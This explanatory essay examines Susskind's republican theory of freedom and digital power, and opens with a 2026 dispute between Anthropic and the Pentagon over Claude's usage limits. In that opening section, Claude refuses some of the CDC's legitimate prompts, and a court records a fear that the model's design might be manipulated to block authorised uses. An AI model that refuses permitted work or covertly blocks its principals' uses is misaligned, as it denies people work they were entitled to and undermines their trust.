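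Firms can also limit a model's users by means other than training. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. It also runs safeguards that detect activity it considers harmful and can sometimes intervene, and it requires users to accept a usage policy. The usage policy is like a sign on Lessig's door, while the other two layers are closer to a lock.

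In 2025, rules that Anthropic had written for the general public temporarily limited what the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could do. The agency was using the company's commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. The court found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently.

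### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's deliberate limits on the state's use of Claude caused far more trouble. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the reasons in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He explained that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that powerful AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up. He also considered current systems too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

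Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Susskind makes a similar complaint about tech firms, but this one came from one of the most powerful states in the world. Nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the company had chosen its limits in private.

But according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor see directly how the department used the model. The government had many ways to pressure Anthropic. Hegseth threatened to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions, and then designated it a supply chain risk. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

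In August the California court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation made under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the department considered authorised. Anthropic would then be making those uses technically impossible rather than only forbidding them. The California court had found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

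In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

Susskind's idea of domination applies to both sides. The department objected to a power that Anthropic might use one day, much as Nora could object to Torvald's. Anthropic faced a government that could punish it for refusing a contract term. But the department could escape the other side's power more easily than Anthropic could. Hegseth could turn to other suppliers, and the California court agreed that the department was free to do so. Users of a dominant social network often lack such an alternative.

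The Americans who would be surveilled had no say in the contract. Anthropic's terms gave them some protection against the use of Claude for mass surveillance, but only until the department found a supplier that did not insist on such terms.

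## Why Susskind says digital power must be legitimate and accountable

Whichever side wins the dispute over Claude, ordinary Americans will live under terms that a company or a government department chose for them. Susskind thinks such people are not fully free, even if the terms happen to suit them. Future Politics presents his view as one of six possible views on freedom and technology, and it is easiest to understand alongside the other five.

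### Six views of a locked fridge

The book's smart fridge shames its owner over late-night snacks but always opens. The six positions are easier to tell apart with an invented fridge that locks itself from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Reader summarises all six from the book (pp. 164 and 205).

*Digital libertarianism* treats freedom as freedom from technology and holds that nobody should have to use a technology. A digital libertarian would not mind if someone chose to buy the locking fridge, but would object to a landlord who installed one in a rented flat.

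*Digital liberalism* is the view that engineers should design technology to give everybody as much liberty as possible. A fridge could lock at certain hours, but its owner should be able to set those hours and override the lock. This is harder when people share the fridge. If one flatmate wants the lock to help with a diet and another works nights, the engineers might have to fit a lock to only one shelf.

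Under *digital confederalism*, people should be able to move between systems based on whose code they prefer. A lock on a fridge is then acceptable as long as the owner can switch to a fridge with different rules. A monopoly would prevent such moves, whether a company or the state held it.

*Digital paternalism* and *digital moralism* could both justify locking the fridge. A paternalist wants technology to protect people from the harmful consequences of their own actions, and might lock the fridge for the sake of the owner's health. A moralist wants technology to steer people away from immoral lives, and might lock it because gluttony is a vice. A moralist would support a fridge that refused to release a single beer on a holy day, but a paternalist would not, because one beer would do the owner no harm.

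Susskind's own view, *digital republicanism*, is that nobody should be subject to the arbitrary power of those who control digital technology. Suppose a fridge never locks, but its maker could add a lock overnight with a software update. A digital republican would object even before any update, because the owner can eat at night only as long as the maker allows it, though a digital liberal might find nothing wrong. The republican could accept a lock that the household had voted for and could vote to remove.

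Republicanism is mainly about who should decide, whereas liberalism, paternalism and moralism are about what the technology should do. Someone could consistently be a liberal about the design of fridges and a republican about who controls them. Confederalism is a closer rival, since the ability to leave also limits a company's power, but Susskind wants more than that because he doubts people can really leave.

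### The argument from domination

Susskind gave a clear version of his argument in the 2023 interview with Democracy Paradox. In steps, it is roughly this:

1. Whoever controls a powerful technology can change its rules at will.
2. People are unfree if someone can treat them badly at will, even if that person never does.
3. So good behaviour by a firm or a state does not make people free, and neither does replacing its leader with a better one.
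4. To be free, people must be able to understand the power over them, challenge it and influence how its holder uses it.

Susskind compares the demand for accountable digital power with older struggles. Republicans who opposed monarchy "didn't just want nicer kings or nicer queens"; they wanted to abolish kingship. In employment, republicans likewise demand rights at work rather than kinder bosses. He therefore sees little point in wishing that Twitter still had its previous owners.

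In a 2022 interview, Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, Susskind discussed Facebook's creation of an Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews the company's decisions and has overturned some of them. He called this a positive step in one way, but objected that the board's existence depended on the goodwill of Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at the company. He expects firms in a competitive market to do as little as they can get away with when good behaviour is optional.

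A defender of negative liberty can reject the second step. On that view, a kind king's subjects are free now, though they risk losing that freedom later. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the maker will lock the fridge, the owner has lost very little freedom.

A republican can reply that dependence on a company changes how people behave even if the company never uses its power. A shop that gets most of its customers through one search engine has a reason not to annoy the company that runs it. But a defender of negative liberty can count this as a loss of freedom too, since the shop is responding to an implied threat. The two sides then disagree only about cases where a company doesn't use its power and nobody fears that it will.

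Here the republican relies on the judgement that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Almost everyone accepts this about slavery, where the master controls nearly everything. Similar reasoning is much less convincing for a fridge, because the maker controls only a small part of the owner's life. Susskind's argument is therefore stronger if he is right that a few firms and states will control much more of what people do.

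Susskind does not object to power as such, but he wants people who control powerful technology to have duties like those of doctors and parents. Doctors have power over patients and parents over children, and because the law recognises that one side is stronger, it gives that side duties that do not depend on any contract. Such duties can be stricter or looser, so it would be more accurate to say that accountability makes people freer than to say that it makes them free.

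Legitimacy concerns whether someone has the right to make a rule, whereas accountability concerns whether they have to answer for it. A company that let outside judges review its decisions would be more accountable, but its users might still ask why it was making rules about political speech at all. Susskind therefore wants citizens to help make the rules as well as to have ways of complaining about them.

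### Transparency and audit

In Reader's summary, digital republicanism, whose slogan is "programme or be programmed", requires people to understand how technologies work, what values they contain, and who designed them and why. People should also help shape how these technologies develop.

This is a lot to ask of people who are busy with other things. Susskind told Borek that technology is causing a "re-magification" of the world. Weber thought science had replaced magic as a way to explain things, but people now live among machines they barely understand. Susskind thinks a decent grasp of these machines is enough to regulate them, and that nobody needs to be an engineer to understand broadly how machine learning works.

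But a decent grasp would not tell a job applicant why a program had rejected them. Companies often keep their code as a trade secret, and even their own engineers may be unable to explain a particular decision.

One way round the secrecy is an algorithmic audit, which Susskind discussed with the Carnegie Council. A trusted third party would inspect the system without revealing it to the public, much as an accountant checks a company's books. It would then certify that the system met some standard, so the public would not have to take the company's word.

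An auditor can also test a system without understanding how it works. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with similar qualifications apply through a recruitment program, which shortlists 300 of the white applicants and 180 of the Black ones. The gap between 30% and 18% is strong evidence that something is wrong, even if nobody can explain any individual decision. But it does not show whether a particular Black applicant would have been shortlisted if they had been white. The auditor would also have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the program.

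An audit also needs a standard, and existing law does not always supply one. Susskind told Democracy Paradox that Facebook had patented a system for judging people's creditworthiness by that of their friends, and mentioned a finding that people with Hotmail addresses are apparently twice as likely to crash their cars. A lender or insurer could use these patterns and still pass an audit for discrimination by race, sex or age. Some people would call that efficient and others unfair, and an auditor has no special authority to decide who is right.

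Susskind later told Bristol Ideas that governments could use "deliberative mini-publics", groups of perhaps five to 500 citizens who hear evidence and discuss an issue for anything from a weekend to six months. Ireland used one on abortion. Susskind suggests that another could consider whether a big tech merger should go ahead, supplementing elected politicians rather than replacing them.

No country could convene a citizens' panel for every algorithm. More practically, panels and legislatures could decide a few general matters, such as whether insurers may use email addresses, and auditors could check whether companies comply. Most citizens would still not take part directly, but they would have more influence than they get by clicking "I agree".

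### A new separation of powers

Susskind presents his other main remedy in chapter 19 of Future Politics, "Transparency and the New Separation of Powers" (from p. 345). The traditional separation of powers divides a government into a legislature, an executive and courts, so that each can check the others. According to Varghese, the new version would prevent any one company or state from monopolising digital power, and would put checks on force, scrutiny and perception-control.

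Suppose the fridge's maker also keeps a record of everything its customers eat and runs the country's most popular search engine. The company could lock the door, use the record to work out which customers would put up with it, and push complaints down the search results. Three separate companies would find this much harder, even if each was just as selfish.

Many useful services need more than one form of power. A social network has to choose which posts to show (perception-control), and it usually collects data about its users to help it choose. If it can delete posts, it also has force. A law that gave each form of power to a different company would break up almost every social network. A more workable law might limit how far a company could extend its power from one part of life into another.

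Separating power among companies would not by itself make them accountable. Three companies that answer to no one could each still mistreat their users. Under the traditional separation of powers, a court can overturn a minister's decision, so the new version would also need bodies with the authority to overrule one another.

### The danger of a stronger state

In 2018, Susskind warned against having governments take over these powers, even if companies cannot be trusted with them. He was more emphatic in 2022, when he told Bristol Ideas that "the last thing I would want" was for regulation merely to move unaccountable power from corporations to governments. A citizen is no freer when a ministry, rather than a manufacturer, can lock them out of their fridge.

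His second book, The Digital Republic (2022), makes this warning one of its four principles. The "preservation principle" is that the democratic state must survive. The "domination principle" is that law should reduce the unaccountable power of digital technology. The "democracy principle" is that powerful technologies should reflect the values of the people who live under them. The "parsimony principle" is that the state itself should not have too much power.

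These principles can conflict. A regulator with enough power to inspect the largest tech firms may also be able to bully them. Susskind tries to limit this danger on social media by keeping the state out of decisions about individual posts. Parliament would set general aims, each platform would choose how to meet them, and a regulator would judge whether its systems were adequate. One of his examples is a duty to have adequate systems for removing misinformation about vaccines.

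This is better than having a minister delete posts, but it still gives the state some influence over speech. A platform that fears a penalty may remove accurate posts as well as false ones, and a regulator can encourage this by demanding more from the platform's systems. Courts and a legislature would therefore need to oversee the regulator as well as the companies.

### Whether the remedies are too thin

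Varghese praises Future Politics but thinks its remedies "lack detail". He asks how anyone can make an algorithm transparent when it is too complex for people to understand. He also doubts that national institutions can enforce a separation of powers on companies that operate in many countries.

Susskind has a partial answer in the book, which Boston Review quotes: "It isn't intended to offer specific regulatory proposals." He told the Centre for Public Impact that he was reluctant to give a "definitive blueprint" for an ideal future. A work of political theory can fairly leave the drafting of laws to others. That answers the complaint about missing detail, but if no institution could make complex systems accountable, the principle would be flawed too.

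The Digital Republic makes more specific proposals, and the most useful one here concerns the burden of proof. People who allege discrimination usually have to prove it, which is very hard if the decision came from a system they cannot inspect. Susskind would require them only to make a credible allegation, and the company would then have to show that its system complied with the law. The company could not defend itself by saying the system was too opaque for anyone to tell.

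This partly answers Varghese's point about complexity, because the company would not necessarily have to explain each decision. It could use other evidence, such as audit results. If it had no convincing evidence, it would lose, so it would have a reason to build systems it could test. But some companies might abandon accurate, lawful systems because they were hard to defend.

The proposal would do little for people who do not know they have a complaint. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect their rights. It also describes the law on AI as patchy, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them.

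The committee also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Susskind generally puts the burden of proof on the company that designed the technology, but he also describes a proposal to put it on whoever operates the system, which may be a different company. A small employer that buys a recruitment program may know no more about how the program works than the applicants do. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which will often be the developer.

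Susskind also wants senior people in the tech industry to have professional duties. He is a barrister, and his regulator can fine him or end his career if he behaves unethically. He sees no reason why someone who runs a social media platform should have fewer duties than someone who runs a pharmacy. A general duty to act with integrity would also cover technologies invented after lawmakers wrote it.

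Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, develops a similar idea for AI engineers. They would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would write its own standards and police its members. Sharma hopes to move control over system design from companies to engineers. This could make systems safer, because an engineer who could lose their licence has a reason to refuse a dangerous instruction. But a republican would ask who holds the engineers to account, since users would have no more say than before. Susskind accepts professional regulators partly because the government also has some oversight of them.

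### When nobody is in charge

In Philip Pettit's example of domination, a husband has power over his wife. Republican philosophers disagree about whether domination can also occur when nobody in particular is in charge. Some think only agents, meaning people or organised groups, can dominate anyone, while others think social structures can too.

The disagreement matters for digital technology. Suppose ten companies make fridges, and all of them want to remove the night-time lock. But insurers give such a large discount to households with locking fridges that any company that removed the lock would go bankrupt. No maker can change the rule at will, so on the narrower view none of them dominates its customers, even though the customers are still locked out.

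When Susskind refers to "the idea of a Zuckerberg or Musk", he seems to have in mind people who act by choice. But he told Bristol Ideas that the tech industry suffers from "market individualism", the belief that society works best when individuals pursue their own interests and the state does little beyond supporting property and contracts. He argues that social media companies compete for attention, so popular ideas spread even if they are false. On this account, the head of a platform is less like a king, because if the platform behaves better, a rival may take its users.

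Susskind's remedies deal with this problem better than his argument from domination does. A right of appeal helps when a company abuses its discretion, but not when the market leaves it little discretion. Legally binding standards apply to every competitor, so no company loses business by behaving well. Susskind also favours standards because some harms are collective. If social networks together make democracy work worse, the harm to each citizen may be too small or too vague to justify a lawsuit.

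### Accountability across borders

Susskind answers doubts about regulating global companies by pointing out that they already follow different rules in different places. A swastika posted on Twitter may be visible in the United States but not in Germany. He thinks this is right because democracies disagree about speech. France bans Holocaust denial and the United States does not, and he sees no reason why people in either country should live under the other's rules.

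A country with strict rules may lose business to countries with looser ones. Susskind answers that the European Union and the United States are large enough to set standards that others will follow. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, German carmakers changed their products to keep selling there.

This may well work, but it is hard to reconcile with his democracy principle. If a company adopts European rules worldwide because that is cheaper, people in Kenya will live under rules made by politicians they cannot vote for. Even if the European regulator means well, their position would be somewhat like that of subjects under a kind king. Kenya could pass its own law, but the company might leave a small market rather than redesign its product.

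Richard Coughlin argues in E-International Relations that Future Politics largely ignores relations between states, although digital systems depend on them. For example, many rely on satellites, which another country could destroy in a war. A democracy could hold all its own tech firms to account and still be vulnerable to a foreign government.

The Digital Republic does not fill this gap, because Susskind limits its proposals to democracies with the rule of law, leaving out countries such as China and Russia. But a democracy that fears falling behind these rivals may be reluctant to let auditors or citizens' panels slow down its most powerful systems, particularly those it wants for its armed forces.
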